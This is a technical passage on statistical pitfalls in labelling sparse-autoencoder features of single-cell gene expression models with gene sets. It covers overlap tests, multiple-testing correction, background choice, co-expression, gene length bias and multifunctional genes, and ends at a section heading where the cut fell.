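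Ranking genes by their correlation with a feature reintroduces the problem of co-expression. If a feature depends on one gene, all the genes that rise and fall with it will also rank highly, and the whole pathway may appear enriched. Permuting gene labels doesn't correct for this, because it compares a pathway whose genes are often co-expressed with random gene sets that have no shared expression pattern. The real pathway can therefore look exceptional too easily.

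Claye and colleagues rank genes by their attribution scores instead, so that pathways whose genes influence the feature score higher in GSEA. The model's input still limits what they can find. A Gene Ontology process has on average only 3.6 genes among the 1,200 that scGPT receives, so a minimum of 15 genes, as in *TwinPurify*, would exclude most processes. Of scVI's 8,000 genes, 5,113 belong to no process.

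Average activation is less suitable for GSEA. A sparse feature may be clearly active on a few dozen genes and average at or near zero on thousands of others. The order of those thousands is mostly noise or ties, so the full ranking adds little information beyond the top genes.

### Active on a gene, or affecting it

A top-gene list shows on which genes the feature is active, while attribution shows which genes in the input change its activation. Neither shows which of the model's predictions the feature changes.

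In a transformer, the genes where a feature is active, the genes that cause it to be active, and the genes whose predictions it affects can be three different sets, because each layer moves information between positions. A feature might be active at the position of CDK1 because TOP2A is strongly expressed in the same cell, and later layers might use it to predict AURKB. All three genes are involved in cell division, so they would lead to the same label. But if a feature is active on the genes of one process and affects predictions about another, its top-gene list shows only the first process. Later layers may also not use a feature at all, so even a feature with a clear gene list may have no effect on predictions.

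In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov calls a feature's 15 top genes "driver genes". The term can mislead, because the selection uses average activation and does not test whether the genes drive the feature or whether the feature drives anything else.

*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) identified a multiDGD feature that rises as red blood cells develop. It set the feature to its maximum in four types of cell and compared the model's predicted expression before and after. The paper reports a different set of genes and different Gene Ontology terms for each cell type, although the terms overlapped in function, with ion balance and gas transport prominent. A single gene list for this feature would therefore depend on which cells the researcher used.

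Some analyses need to measure how each gene affects the model's final answer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) traces a predicted cell type back through the network and divides the prediction score among the input genes. It then compares the genes that contributed most with known markers of that cell type. This comparison tests whether the model uses a biological signal to make the prediction, which activations alone cannot show.

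All of these effects occur inside a model. Kendiukhov distinguishes this model-internal causality from biological causality, which is regulation in real cells. If lowering the input value for one gene reduces a feature's activation, the model uses that gene to compute the feature, but the gene doesn't necessarily regulate any of the others on the list.

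## The overlap test and the correction for many tests

Suppose three genes on a feature's 20-gene list belong to a term with 150 genes. To decide whether this is a match, a researcher needs to know how often a random 20-gene list would share at least three genes with the term. The databases contain thousands of terms, so the researcher also has to allow for the other terms that could have matched.

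### The test for one term

Kendiukhov used the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test for the atlas. The test depends on four numbers. $N$ is the number of genes in the background, meaning the genes that could have entered the list. $K$ is the number of background genes that belong to the term, $n$ is the length of the list, and $k$ is the number of genes that the list and the term share. With a background of 15,000 genes, the example gives this table:

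| | In the term | Not in the term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Not on the list | 147 | 14,833 | 14,980 |
| Total | 150 | 14,850 | 15,000 |

The test compares the list with random lists of $n$ different genes, on which every background gene is equally likely to appear. The number of term genes on such a list, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the p-value is

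$$p = P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}} .$$

Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ genes from $a$. The denominator counts all possible lists, and the numerator counts those with exactly $i$ genes from the term. The sum includes overlaps larger than $k$ because they would be even stronger evidence. The test is one-sided because it ignores unusually small overlaps.

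A random list contains $nK/N = 0.2$ genes from the term on average, and about 82% of random lists contain none. The exact p-values fall quickly as the overlap grows:

| Genes shared with the 150-gene term | p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.18 |
| 2 or more | 0.017 |
| 3 or more | 0.00099 |
| 4 or more | 0.000041 |
| 5 or more | 0.0000013 |

About one random list in a thousand shares three or more genes with the term. This calculation assumes that the list is random, so the result does not mean that the feature has a 99.9% chance of representing the term. The test also ignores the order of the list, so the three genes count the same whether they rank first or last among the top 20 by activity.

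*A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis* lists the chi-squared and binomial tests as common alternatives. The binomial test gives almost the same p-value here, 0.0010. The chi-squared test is an approximation for larger counts and is very inaccurate when the expected overlap is only 0.2. Without a continuity correction, it gives a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for three shared genes, which is about three million times too small. The exact test is the safe choice for lists as short as those from SAE features. The guide also recommends always reporting the background, since a larger $N$ gives the same overlap a smaller p-value.

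This test favors broad terms, which is one reason generic matches pass it so easily. Mubeen and colleagues note that over-representation analysis tends to give larger gene sets lower p-values. For the 150-gene term, one shared gene is five times the expected number and gives a p-value of 0.18. For a 1,500-gene term, ten shared genes are also five times the expected number, but the p-value is 0.000007.

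### Testing pairs from STRING and TRRUST

The same formula applies when the term is the set of recorded targets of one transcription factor. $K$ is then the number of those targets in the background. If a factor has 60 recorded targets and three of them are on the list, the p-value is 0.000066.

The formula can also test the number of STRING links within a list, with pairs of proteins in place of genes. A background of 15,000 proteins contains about 112 million pairs. If 1% of those pairs are linked, finding seven or more links among the 190 pairs in a 20-protein list has a p-value of about 0.003.

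That p-value is too small if the list includes a protein with many partners. The formula treats the 190 pairs as independent draws, but each protein is in 19 of them. A list of 19 unrelated proteins and one linked to 30% of all the others will often reach seven links. A fairer comparison uses random lists whose proteins have similar numbers of partners to those on the real list. With 10,000 random lists, though, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001, which may not be small enough after correction for many features.

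The same approach works for TRRUST if the researcher counts recorded pairs in which both the factor and its target are on the list. If a database recorded 8,000 pairs among 15,000 genes, only about 1.3% of random 20-gene lists would contain at least one. But a single pair is weak evidence when a researcher tests thousands of features, because among thousands of random lists, dozens would contain a pair.

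For Geneformer's first layer, Kendiukhov reports 155 matches with TRRUST's sets of transcription factor targets, 42 with its individual factor-target pairs, and 302 results from STRING. The layer's total of 23,959 matches equals the sum of the results for Gene Ontology, KEGG, Reactome and TRRUST target sets, so it excludes STRING and the individual TRRUST pairs. This is possibly because those two tests counted links within each list, which gives no term to record as a match, but Kendiukhov's description of the method does not specify this. Across all 18 layers, TRRUST target sets make up 2,222 of 336,067 matches, or 0.7%, so nearly all of the atlas's matches concern shared processes and pathways, and very few concern regulation.

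### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A threshold of 0.05 is far too lax for thousands of tests. If a researcher compared one random list with 5,000 terms of 150 genes each, the list would have about 84 false matches, because two shared genes give a p-value of 0.017 and would be enough for a match.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving $0.05/5{,}000 = 0.00001$. It keeps the chance of even one false match below 5%. The documentation of an enrichment tool, pathXcite's *Hypergeometric test, Odds Ratios, Z-scores & FDR Control*, recommends this kind of correction for ten or fewer tests, or when any false positive would be unacceptable. Its default is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The FDR is the expected share of false matches among all the matches declared significant. For $m$ tests and a chosen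 FDR of $\alpha$, the procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $p_{(m)}$ the largest.
2. Compare each $p_{(r)}$ with its own cut-off, $r\alpha/m$.
3. Find the largest rank $r$ at which the p-value is at or below its cut-off, and declare that test and every test with a smaller p-value significant.

Suppose there are ten tests and $\alpha$ is 0.05. These are the six smallest p-values, and the other four are all above 0.2:

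| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.030 | No |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so the first five tests are significant, including the fourth, even though its p-value was above its own cut-off. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first would have been significant.

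The cut-offs rise because $m$ tests with no real effect would produce, on average, at most $mt$ p-values below a cut-off $t$. If $r$ tests pass at $t = r\alpha/m$, at most $r\alpha$ of them should be false, which is a share of $\alpha$. This guarantee holds on average over repeated analyses, so the share of false matches in any one analysis can be higher or lower.

Software often reports a q-value, which is the smallest FDR at which a test would pass. The fifth test has a q-value of $10 \times 0.024/5 = 0.048$. The fourth test has the same q-value, because it becomes significant as soon as the fifth does.

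In the family of 5,000 terms, a single match needs a p-value of at most 0.00001, the same as with Bonferroni. Four shared genes are not enough for a 150-gene term (0.000041), but five are (0.0000013). The number needed depends on the size of the term:

| Genes in the term | Expected overlap | Shared genes needed | p-value at that overlap | p-value with one gene fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.0000009 | 0.00018 |
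| 150 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0000013 | 0.000041 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 10 | 0.000007 | 0.000059 |

For a term with only three genes, two shared genes are enough for a significant overlap. Many analyses exclude very small terms for this reason, and very large ones because they are uninformative. *Enhancing Interpretation of Functional Enrichment Analysis Results with Advanced Network Visualizations* gives 500 genes as a common upper limit.

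The requirement is less strict when several terms match the same list. If five 150-gene terms each share four genes with the list, each has a p-value of 0.000041. The cut-off for the fifth-smallest p-value is $5 \times 0.00001 = 0.00005$, so all five terms pass. This is likely in Gene Ontology because it has many similar terms, so an overlap that would not pass for one term alone can pass because the ontology contains near-copies of that term.

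The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence. pathXcite offers a stricter version, Benjamini-Yekutieli, whose guarantee holds under any dependence. It divides every cut-off by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$, which is about 9.1 for 5,000 tests. The first cut-off becomes 0.0000011, so the 150-gene term would need six shared genes.

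*Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) surveyed published enrichment analyses and found that only about 54% reported an appropriate correction for multiple tests.

### Terms that share no genes with the list

The number of tests, $m$, should include the terms that have no genes in common with the list. These terms have a p-value of 1 and so can't match, but the researcher or the software only knows this after comparing them with the list, and each comparison could have produced an overlap by chance.

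In the running example, a random list shares at least one gene with about 911 of the 5,000 terms. If the software keeps only these terms, the first cut-off rises from 0.00001 to $0.05/911 = 0.000055$, so four shared genes, with a p-value of 0.000041, are enough to pass. But the correction's assumptions no longer hold for the remaining p-values, because among terms that share at least one gene with the list, the chance of sharing four or more is 0.00023, over five times the p-value.

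The effect on a random list is large. If the terms are independent, such a list shares four or more genes with an average of $5{,}000 \times 0.000041 = 0.21$ terms. When many independent events are each unlikely and $\lambda$ of them occur on average, the chance of at least one is about $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, which is 19% here. Correcting for all 5,000 tests raises the threshold to five shared genes and lowers the chance to 0.6%. The researcher would report an FDR of 5% in both cases.

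Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that clusterProfiler, a popular R package, discards these terms. The R function fora does not. They compared results with and without the error for seven gene expression datasets and nine collections of gene sets. The number of significant terms hardly changed for lists of 2,000 genes, but the two sets of results had noticeably less in common for lists shorter than 500 genes, especially with Gene Ontology and Reactome, whose terms mostly contain few genes.

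In simulated data where Ziemann and colleagues knew which gene sets had changed, fixing the error raised precision (the share of reported sets that were correct) by 11.7% on average, but lowered recall (the share of changed sets that the analysis found) by 16.6%. The shortest list they tested had 125 genes. A feature's 20-gene list overlaps with fewer terms, so the error is probably worse for SAE features than in any of their comparisons.

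A researcher can legitimately reduce the number of tests by choosing terms before looking at the list. For example, excluding every term with fewer than five genes in the background is acceptable because the choice doesn't depend on the result.

### Which tests to correct together

Statisticians call the set of tests that share one correction a family. An analysis of SAE features has several possible families. Suppose a researcher tests each of a model's 4,000 features against five databases of 1,000 terms each. The researcher could correct each feature separately within each database (1,000 tests per family), correct each feature across all the databases (5,000 tests per family), or correct everything together (20 million tests).

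A smaller family of tests has a higher first cut-off. For example, the transcription factor with 60 recorded targets, three of them on the list, has a p-value of 0.000066. If the database covers 500 factors and the researcher corrects those tests separately, the first cut-off is 0.0001 and the factor matches. If the family also includes 5,000 terms from other databases, the first cut-off is 0.000009 and the factor no longer matches, unless the feature has several other matches that raise the cut-off.

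The largest family of tests does not always have the strictest cut-off. With 20 million tests, a single match would need a p-value of at most $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. But if 20,000 tests pass, the cut-off for the last of them is $20{,}000 \times 0.05 / 20{,}000{,}000 = 0.00005$. This is five times the cut-off for a single match when each feature has its own family of 5,000 tests. A feature that shares four genes with a single 150-gene term would then match because other features in the same model have many strong matches. It could lose this match if the researcher removed those other features, even though its own genes would stay the same.

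The choice also affects any score that counts matches. *scE2TM* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for models that describe cells as mixtures of topics, based partly on how many different pathways the topics match. A model could score higher just because its evaluation used smaller families of tests, so a fair comparison needs the same correction for every model.

*Scalable context-dependent single-cell eQTL mapping reveals disease-relevant regulatory variation beyond static models*, which looks for genetic variants that affect gene expression, corrected each enrichment analysis separately. It tested two gene sets against Gene Ontology, Reactome and KEGG, with a stated background of 16,636 genes, of which 12,547 had a usable identifier. Separate corrections are easy to defend when a reader will look at each result individually, but harder to defend when the result of interest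 is the number of features with any match in any database.

In *scCTM*, Uthamacumaran (2026) corrected all the tests as a single family and reported everything needed to check the correction. Uthamacumaran trained a neural network on brain tumour cells and extracted ten lists of up to 30 important genes. Each list was tested against Gene Ontology biological processes, with a background of 14,653 genes, and Reactome pathways, with a background of 11,375. The tests used only terms with 3 to 500 background genes. One Benjamini-Hochberg correction covered all 73,790 tests, including those with no overlap. Some plots show only terms with at least two shared genes, but Uthamacumaran applied this filter after the correction, so it does not affect the q-values.

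A reader can reconstruct the threshold from these details. The analysis found 52 matches, so the final cut-off was $52 \times 0.05/73{,}790$, or about 0.000035, and on average at most about 2.6 of the 52 matches should be false. A label can still be wrong when the analysis is fully reported. A Reactome pathway named after the FASTK family of genes had a q-value of $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$ for two of the lists, but Uthamacumaran notes that mitochondrial transcripts, not FASTK-family genes, produced the match.

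Kendiukhov reports using Fisher's exact test and a Benjamini-Hochberg FDR of 0.05 for the atlas, but does not report the background gene set or which tests were corrected together. The expected number of chance matches depends on both.

### How often chance alone annotates a feature

An annotation rate counts features, whereas the FDR is the expected share of matches that are false. To relate the two, we need to know how often a feature with no real match to any term will have at least one chance match and count as annotated.

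If each feature has its own correction across all the databases, then any match for a feature with no real match is false. The share of false matches for that feature is 1 if it has any matches and 0 otherwise. The FDR is the expected value of this share, so it equals the probability that the feature has at least one match. The correction keeps the FDR at or below 5%, so at most about 5% of features with no real match will count as annotated.

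If the researcher corrects each database separately, the feature has five opportunities to match by chance. If the databases were independent, the chance of at least one match would be up to $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$. The real databases overlap a great deal, so chance matches tend to fall on the same features, which lowers the figure. It would be 5% if all five databases gave chance matches to exactly the same features.

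For a single pooled correction, let $F$ be the number of features, $T$ the number of terms, and $R$ the total number of matches. The family has $FT$ tests, so the final cut-off is

$$t = \frac{\alpha R}{FT} .$$

A feature with no real match has $T$ tests, and each passes with a probability of at most $t$. The expected number of chance matches is therefore at most

$$\lambda = Tt = \frac{\alpha R}{F},$$

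which is the FDR times the total number of matches, divided by the number of features. The number of terms cancels out. If the chance matches are independent, the share of such features that have at least one is approximately $c = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$.

With 4,000 features and 20,000 matches, $\lambda$ is $0.05 \times 20{,}000/4{,}000 = 0.25$ and $c$ is 22%. The FDR is still 5%, but far more than 5% of the features without a real match have a false one. This is because real matches tend to concentrate on a minority of features, which may have dozens each, while chance matches are spread across all features.

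Suppose the FDR is 5%, and 1,000 of the 4,000 features have about 19 real matches each while the other 3,000 have none. About 660 of the 3,000 would still be annotated by chance. The annotation rate would be 42%, although only 25% of the features have a real match, and about 40% of the annotated features would have only chance matches.

Correcting each feature separately does not guarantee a low share of false annotations either. If only 100 of the 4,000 features had a real match, up to 195 of the other 3,900 could have a chance match. About two-thirds of the annotated features could then have false annotations.

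If $A$ is the annotation rate and $\pi$ is the share of features with a real match that the test detects, then $A = \pi + (1-\pi)c$, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{A - c}{1 - c} .$$

For an annotation rate of 42% and a $c$ of 22%, this gives about 25%, as in the example. Since $c$ is an upper limit under these assumptions, the formula gives a lower limit for $\pi$. It can't identify which features have the real matches.

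The actual rates of chance annotation should usually be below these limits, because the test's p-values are discrete. An overlap is a whole number of genes, so the p-value jumps from 0.000041 to 0.0000013 with nothing in between. With a cut-off of 0.00001, a 150-gene term passes by chance with a probability of 0.0000013, about an eighth of what the cut-off allows. The size of the effect depends on where the cut-off lies between two possible p-values:

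| Tests in one family | Relevant cut-off | Shared genes needed | Upper limit on chance annotation | Actual chance if all terms have 150 genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, one database (1,000) | 0.00005 | 4 | 23% | 19% |
| One feature, all databases (5,000) | 0.00001 | 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| All features, all databases (20 million, with 20,000 matches) | 0.00005 | 4 | 22% | 19% |

The effect is weaker for broad terms because their p-values change in smaller steps. If all 5,000 terms had 1,500 genes and each feature had its own correction, the chance of a false annotation would be 3.4%, compared with 0.5% if they all had 15 genes. Real databases contain terms of many sizes, so the chance lies somewhere between these two figures.

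Overlapping terms also lower the number of affected features. If a random list shares five genes with one term, it is likely to match several related terms too. The same expected number of chance matches is then concentrated in fewer features, so $1 - e^{-\lambda}$ overestimates the share of features with at least one. Differences between features have the same effect. For example, a few lists of well-studied genes, which belong to many terms, can account for most of the chance matches.

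The limits depend on the null hypothesis that every background gene is equally likely to be on the list, independently of the others. Mubeen and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic because genes are co-expressed, and that a test ignoring co-expression can produce more false positives.

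## How a real overlap can carry the wrong label

The overlap test compares a gene list with random lists, but real lists differ from random ones for reasons unrelated to the process a term names. Each cell expresses only some genes, certain genes have correlated expression in almost any dataset, and a few genes belong to hundreds of terms. Any of these can make an ordinary overlap look exceptional.

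### Genes that could not have been on the list

A gene that the model never receives cannot appear on a feature's list, so it does not belong in the background. Take a list of 20 genes that shares five with a 150-gene term. With a background of 15,000 genes the p-value is 0.0000013, well below the 0.00001 that a single match needs among 5,000 terms. Now suppose that the cells express only 4,000 of those genes, and that 120 of the 4,000 belong to the term. The list and the five shared genes stay the same, but the p-value becomes

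$$p = \sum_{i=5}^{20} \frac{\binom{120}{i}\binom{3880}{20-i}}{\binom{4000}{20}} \approx 0.00024 .$$

| | All 15,000 genes | 4,000 expressed genes |
|---|---|---|
| Term genes in the background | 150 (1%) | 120 (3%) |
| Expected overlap with a 20-gene list | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| p-value for five shared genes | 0.0000013 | 0.00024 |
| Shared genes needed for a match | 5 | 7 |

The p-value is about 190 times larger, so the match is no longer significant. It would still be significant only if the researcher had tested about 200 terms or fewer.

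The change is this large because the cells express 80% of the term's genes but only 27% of genes overall. If they expressed 40 of the term's 150 genes, the term would make up 1% of either background and the p-value would be 0.0000011, almost the same as before. A background that is too large therefore mainly creates matches with terms whose genes nearly every cell expresses, such as those for making proteins or producing energy. If 500 of the 5,000 terms were like the one in the table, and independent, about 11% of random lists of expressed genes would match at least one of them.

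The same mistake can hide matches to specialised processes whose genes are mostly silent in the cells. Suppose the cells express only ten of the term's 150 genes, and three of those ten are on the list. The p-value is 0.000013 with the correct background but 0.00099 with the large one, which makes the match look less significant than it should.

For the atlas of Geneformer and scGPT features, the natural background is the set of genes that the model received in at least one cell. Geneformer's background must be larger than the 2,028 genes of an average cell, because different cells express different genes. scGPT received at most the 1,200 most strongly expressed genes per cell, from a vocabulary of about 60,700. If that whole vocabulary were the background, five genes shared with a 150-gene term would have a p-value of about $1.3 \times 10^{-9}$, a thousandth of the p-value with a background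 of 15,000 genes. Kendiukhov does not report the background, so a reader cannot tell how many matches depend on it. Comparing the two models' annotation rates would require a separate background for each.

### Genes that arrive together

Even with the correct background, the overlap test assumes that genes enter the list independently. Suppose, as an extreme example, that 15,000 genes form 3,000 blocks of five, and the genes in a block always enter a list together. A random 20-gene list then consists of four blocks. If a 150-gene term consists of 30 whole blocks, the list shares at least five genes with the term whenever it contains one of those blocks, which happens 3.9% of the time. The overlap test gives a p-value of 0.0000013 for an overlap of five genes, about 30,000 times too small.

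Real co-expression is much weaker than this, but weak correlation adds up in a large term. Let each of a term's $m$ genes have a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two scores. The variance of their sum is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho] .$$

A test that assumes independence leaves out the factor in square brackets. For 150 genes and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is 8.45, so the sum's standard deviation is about 2.9 times the value used in the test. If the sum follows a normal distribution, a result that should occur by chance once in 100,000 tests occurs in about 7% of them.

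Whether such a result counts as false depends on the null hypothesis. Following the statisticians Goeman and Bühlmann, Mubeen and colleagues distinguish two. The competitive null hypothesis states that the genes in a set are no more strongly associated with the condition than the genes outside it. The self-contained null hypothesis states that none of the genes in the set is associated with the condition. Suppose a drug changes the expression of half of all genes, including half of the genes in some pathway. For that pathway, the self-contained hypothesis is false because the drug changes some of its genes, but the competitive hypothesis is true because the drug changes the same share of genes outside it.

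To simulate chance, competitive methods usually draw random genes, as the over-representation test does, which breaks up any co-expression. Self-contained methods usually shuffle the sample labels, such as which patients are ill and which are healthy. Each sample keeps its full set of expression values, so genes that rise and fall together still do so in the shuffled data. Competitive methods can also shuffle sample labels.

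### How often correlation produces false results

Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, measured the effect in 202 public gene expression datasets from humans and mice. They calculated the average correlation among the genes in each Gene Ontology term and KEGG pathway. Genes in the same set were generally more correlated than random genes, and sets with high correlation on one measuring platform tended to have it on another. This held across cell lines, tissues and diseases. Because pathway genes vary together in most data, finding them together in a particular experiment reveals little about that experiment.

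Gatti and colleagues then shuffled the sample labels of each dataset 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between genes and labels. After each shuffle, they listed the genes with a p-value of 0.05 or less and tested every term for over-representation with a chi-squared test. Their Bonferroni correction should have limited the share of shuffles with any significant term to 5%, but the share was often above 50% and in some datasets above 80%. It was even higher with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

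The chi-squared test may account for part of this, because its p-values are too small when the expected overlap is small. But that would not explain why terms with strongly correlated genes were the most likely to be significant. Terms that were often significant in shuffled data were also often significant in the real data, so some published findings probably depend more on the term than on the experiment. When Gatti and colleagues calculated each term's p-value by comparing its result with its results under shuffled labels, the error rate returned to the intended level.

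A broader comparison puts the over-representation test alongside its alternatives. Tarca, Bhatti and Romero (2013), in *A Comparison of Gene Set Analysis Methods*, ran 16 methods on 42 datasets with more than 1,400 samples. The datasets covered 19 diseases or conditions, each with its own gene set in KEGG or in Metacore, a commercial collection. A good method should rank that gene set near the top. To measure false positives, they shuffled the labels of each dataset 50 times and counted how many gene sets had a p-value below 0.01. These are the results for five of the methods:

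| Method | False positives at the 1% level | Median rank of the relevant gene set (0% is the top) | Median p-value of the relevant gene set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-representation test | 2.5% | 18% | 0.073 |
| CAMERA | 0.5% | 43% | 0.31 |
| PADOG | 2.5% | 10% | 0.096 |
| PLAGE | 1.1% | 25% | 0.0022 |
| GAGE | 37.9% | 36% | 0.0024 |

The 2.5% for the over-representation test and the higher rates that Gatti and colleagues found measure different things. Tarca and colleagues give the share of individual gene sets that are false positives, before any correction for multiple tests, whereas Gatti and colleagues give the share of whole analyses with at least one false positive. With the 259 KEGG gene sets in this comparison, a 2.5% rate gives about six false positives per analysis, when a correct test would produce two or three.

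CAMERA adjusts for the correlation among a set's genes. It had the fewest false positives, but its median p-value for the relevant gene set was 0.31, so it would usually have missed that set. The over-representation test ranked the relevant set well, although its p-values were too small. Its ranking of terms therefore seems more reliable than its threshold, but an annotation rate uses only the threshold.

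### What carries over to features

Gatti and colleagues' error rates do not apply directly to features, because their lists came from comparisons between groups of samples and usually contained hundreds of genes, whereas a feature's list has 20 genes and comes from activations. The same mechanism still applies, though. Geneformer and scGPT learn to predict some genes from others, so their features probably group co-expressed genes together. When a feature's list includes such a group, it overlaps with that group's pathway, and the p-value calculation counts each gene as separate evidence.

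A feature that is active on ten co-expressed pathway genes does overlap with the pathway, but the match is confounded if the model has learned only that the genes are co-expressed. This error differs from a significant pathway in an experiment with shuffled labels, which is false because the labels have no effect on any gene.

The atlas needs a different null control from the sample shuffling that worked for Gatti and colleagues. Its gene lists come from a feature's average activation for each gene across cells. Shuffling the feature's activations among the cells that express a given gene would not change that gene's average, so the list would stay the same.

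Features from cell embeddings are closer to the original setting, because each cell has a single activation that can serve as the label. A researcher can shuffle the activations among cells, rebuild the gene list each time and see how often a term matches. But if the feature is active mainly in monocytes, shuffling among all cells also removes the difference between monocytes and other cells. The real feature would then match any process typical of monocytes much more strongly than the shuffled ones would. Shuffling only among monocytes would test whether the feature follows the process within that cell type.

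### Gene length and other shared properties

The genes in a term can also share a physical property, and then anything that tracks that property will match the term. Gene length is a well-documented example. Standard RNA sequencing breaks RNA into fragments before reading it, so a long molecule produces more fragments than a short one. Genes for ribosomal proteins are markedly short, and genes for the extracellular matrix, the material between cells, are markedly long.

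Mandelboum, Manber and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias*, examined 35 human and mouse datasets. In 30 of them, the change in a gene's expression between treated and untreated samples depended on the gene's length, with a median correlation of 0.18. To test whether this was a biological effect, they also compared replicates, which are repeated samples of the same condition, and found the same link to length in virtually every dataset. Common normalisation methods did not remove the length effect, because its strength varied from sample to sample.

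Gene set enrichment analysis of these replicates regularly produced hundreds of enriched gene sets, even after correction for multiple tests. Many of these sets consisted of unusually short or long genes. Since the samples came from the same condition, the results could not reflect a biological difference of interest. Mandelboum and colleagues used a version of the analysis that shuffles genes rather than samples, so correlation between genes could also have affected the results.

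They then ran CAMERA on seven datasets in which the first analysis had found both a false gene set and one that the treatment was known to affect. In one of these, researchers had treated cells with TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. Without an adjustment for correlation, the p-value was $2 \times 10^{-24}$ for "inflammatory response" and $3 \times 10^{-18}$ for "mitochondrial protein complex", a set of very short genes. With the adjustment, the p-values were 0.007 and 0.19.

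CAMERA removed the false result in all seven datasets, but none of the seven true gene sets remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and two had p-values above 0.05 even before that correction. Correcting the expression data for gene length worked better, removing the false results and keeping the true ones in the examples that Mandelboum and colleagues present.

Gene length may be a minor problem for single-cell models, because many single-cell methods count each RNA molecule once, however long it is. Geneformer's scaling by each gene's median also cancels any length effect that is the same in every cell, though not one that varies between samples. Expression level is more likely to cause a wrong label, because both models receive it as part of their input. Researchers can guard against either problem by measuring the property for every gene and checking whether it explains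 the list before they name a process.

### Genes with many annotations

Some genes belong to far more terms than others, partly because biologists have studied them more and partly because their proteins take part in many processes. Jesse Gillis and Paul Pavlidis call these genes multifunctional. In a 2011 study of methods that predict a gene's function from its partners in a network, they ranked genes by the number of functions already assigned to each. Using that same ranking to predict every function worked surprisingly well, even though it included no information about which genes are partners.

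Lists of multifunctional genes match terms easily. Suppose a database has 5,000 terms of 150 genes each, and 1,500 of the 15,000 background genes are multifunctional and account for half of the annotations. Each of these 1,500 genes belongs to 250 terms, while each of the others belongs to about 28. If the annotations are spread evenly, every term contains 75 of the multifunctional genes.

A random list of 20 multifunctional genes then shares an average of one gene with each term, instead of 0.2. The probability that it shares five or more with a given term is 0.0023, about 1,800 times the test's p-value. Across 5,000 terms, this gives about 12 matches per list, although the genes have nothing in common except their many annotations. A random list from the whole background would give 0.006 matches.

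A feature can match several unrelated labels if it responds to a property that well-studied genes tend to have, such as strong expression in many tissues. It does not need to detect how well studied a gene is. The researcher could then choose whichever label seemed most interesting.

One remedy is to give less weight to genes that belong to many terms. PADOG, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, does this. In Tarca and colleagues' comparison, it ranked the relevant gene set higher than any other method, with a median rank of 10% compared with 18% for the over-representation test. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because PADOG also differs from the over-representation test in other ways. Both had a false positive rate of 2.5%, so the better ranking did not come with more reliable p-values.

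### One gene list, dozens of matches

Even a list without any of these problems usually matches many labels. Suppose ten of a feature's 20 genes belong to a narrow term with 100 genes, and therefore to every broader term above it. Ten shared genes are enough to match a term of up to about 1,500 genes, so if 15 of the broader terms are within that size, the same ten genes produce 16 matches. Gene Ontology also has separate terms for a process, its regulation, and its positive and negative regulation.

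Across all layers of the Geneformer atlas, annotated features average 7.8 matches each, but the most heavily annotated have far more. In *Causal circuit tracing*, Kendiukhov selected 30 features per layer for the number and strength of their matches and counted the terms that connected features share. One feature in the first layer shares 142 terms with another, so its short gene list must have at least 142 matches.

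With so many matches, the choice of label is partly arbitrary. The atlas labels feature 3717 "Cell cycle (G2/M)", while *Causal circuit tracing* labels the same feature "DNA Repair" and finds that it shares 113 terms with a feature for the response to DNA damage. Both labels are defensible, since cells check their DNA for damage before they divide, but they would give a reader different ideas about what the model computes.

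Setting a minimum information content removes the broadest terms. With 15,000 annotated genes, a minimum of 5 bits would exclude a 1,500-gene term (3.3 bits) but keep the 100-gene term (7.2 bits). The researcher should set the minimum before looking at the results.

Pruning can reduce the remaining repetition. One simple method divides the number of genes two terms share by the number that belong to at least one of them, and merges the terms if the result exceeds one half. For a 100-gene term and a 150-gene term that contains it, the result is 0.67, so they merge. But for the same 100-gene term and a 1,500-gene term above it, the result is only 0.07, so both remain, even though the same ten genes on the list produced both matches.

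A better approach works upwards from the narrowest term:

1. Record the match with the narrowest term.
2. Remove that term's genes from the broader terms above it.
3. Test the broader terms again with their remaining genes.

In the example, the broader terms lose all ten shared genes in the second step and no longer match. A broader term would remain only if it also overlapped with the other ten genes on the list. A weakness of the procedure is that it always gives priority to the narrow term. If that term matched by chance, pruning can remove a more accurate broad label and keep the wrong one.

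Pruning can greatly reduce the number of matches, but it barely changes the annotation rate, because each annotated feature normally keeps at least one term. Requiring a minimum information content can lower the rate, because a feature with only broad matches loses its annotation. A paper that reports both the number of matches and the annotation rate should therefore state which of the two steps it used.

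### Disease and nerve labels in a leukaemia cell line

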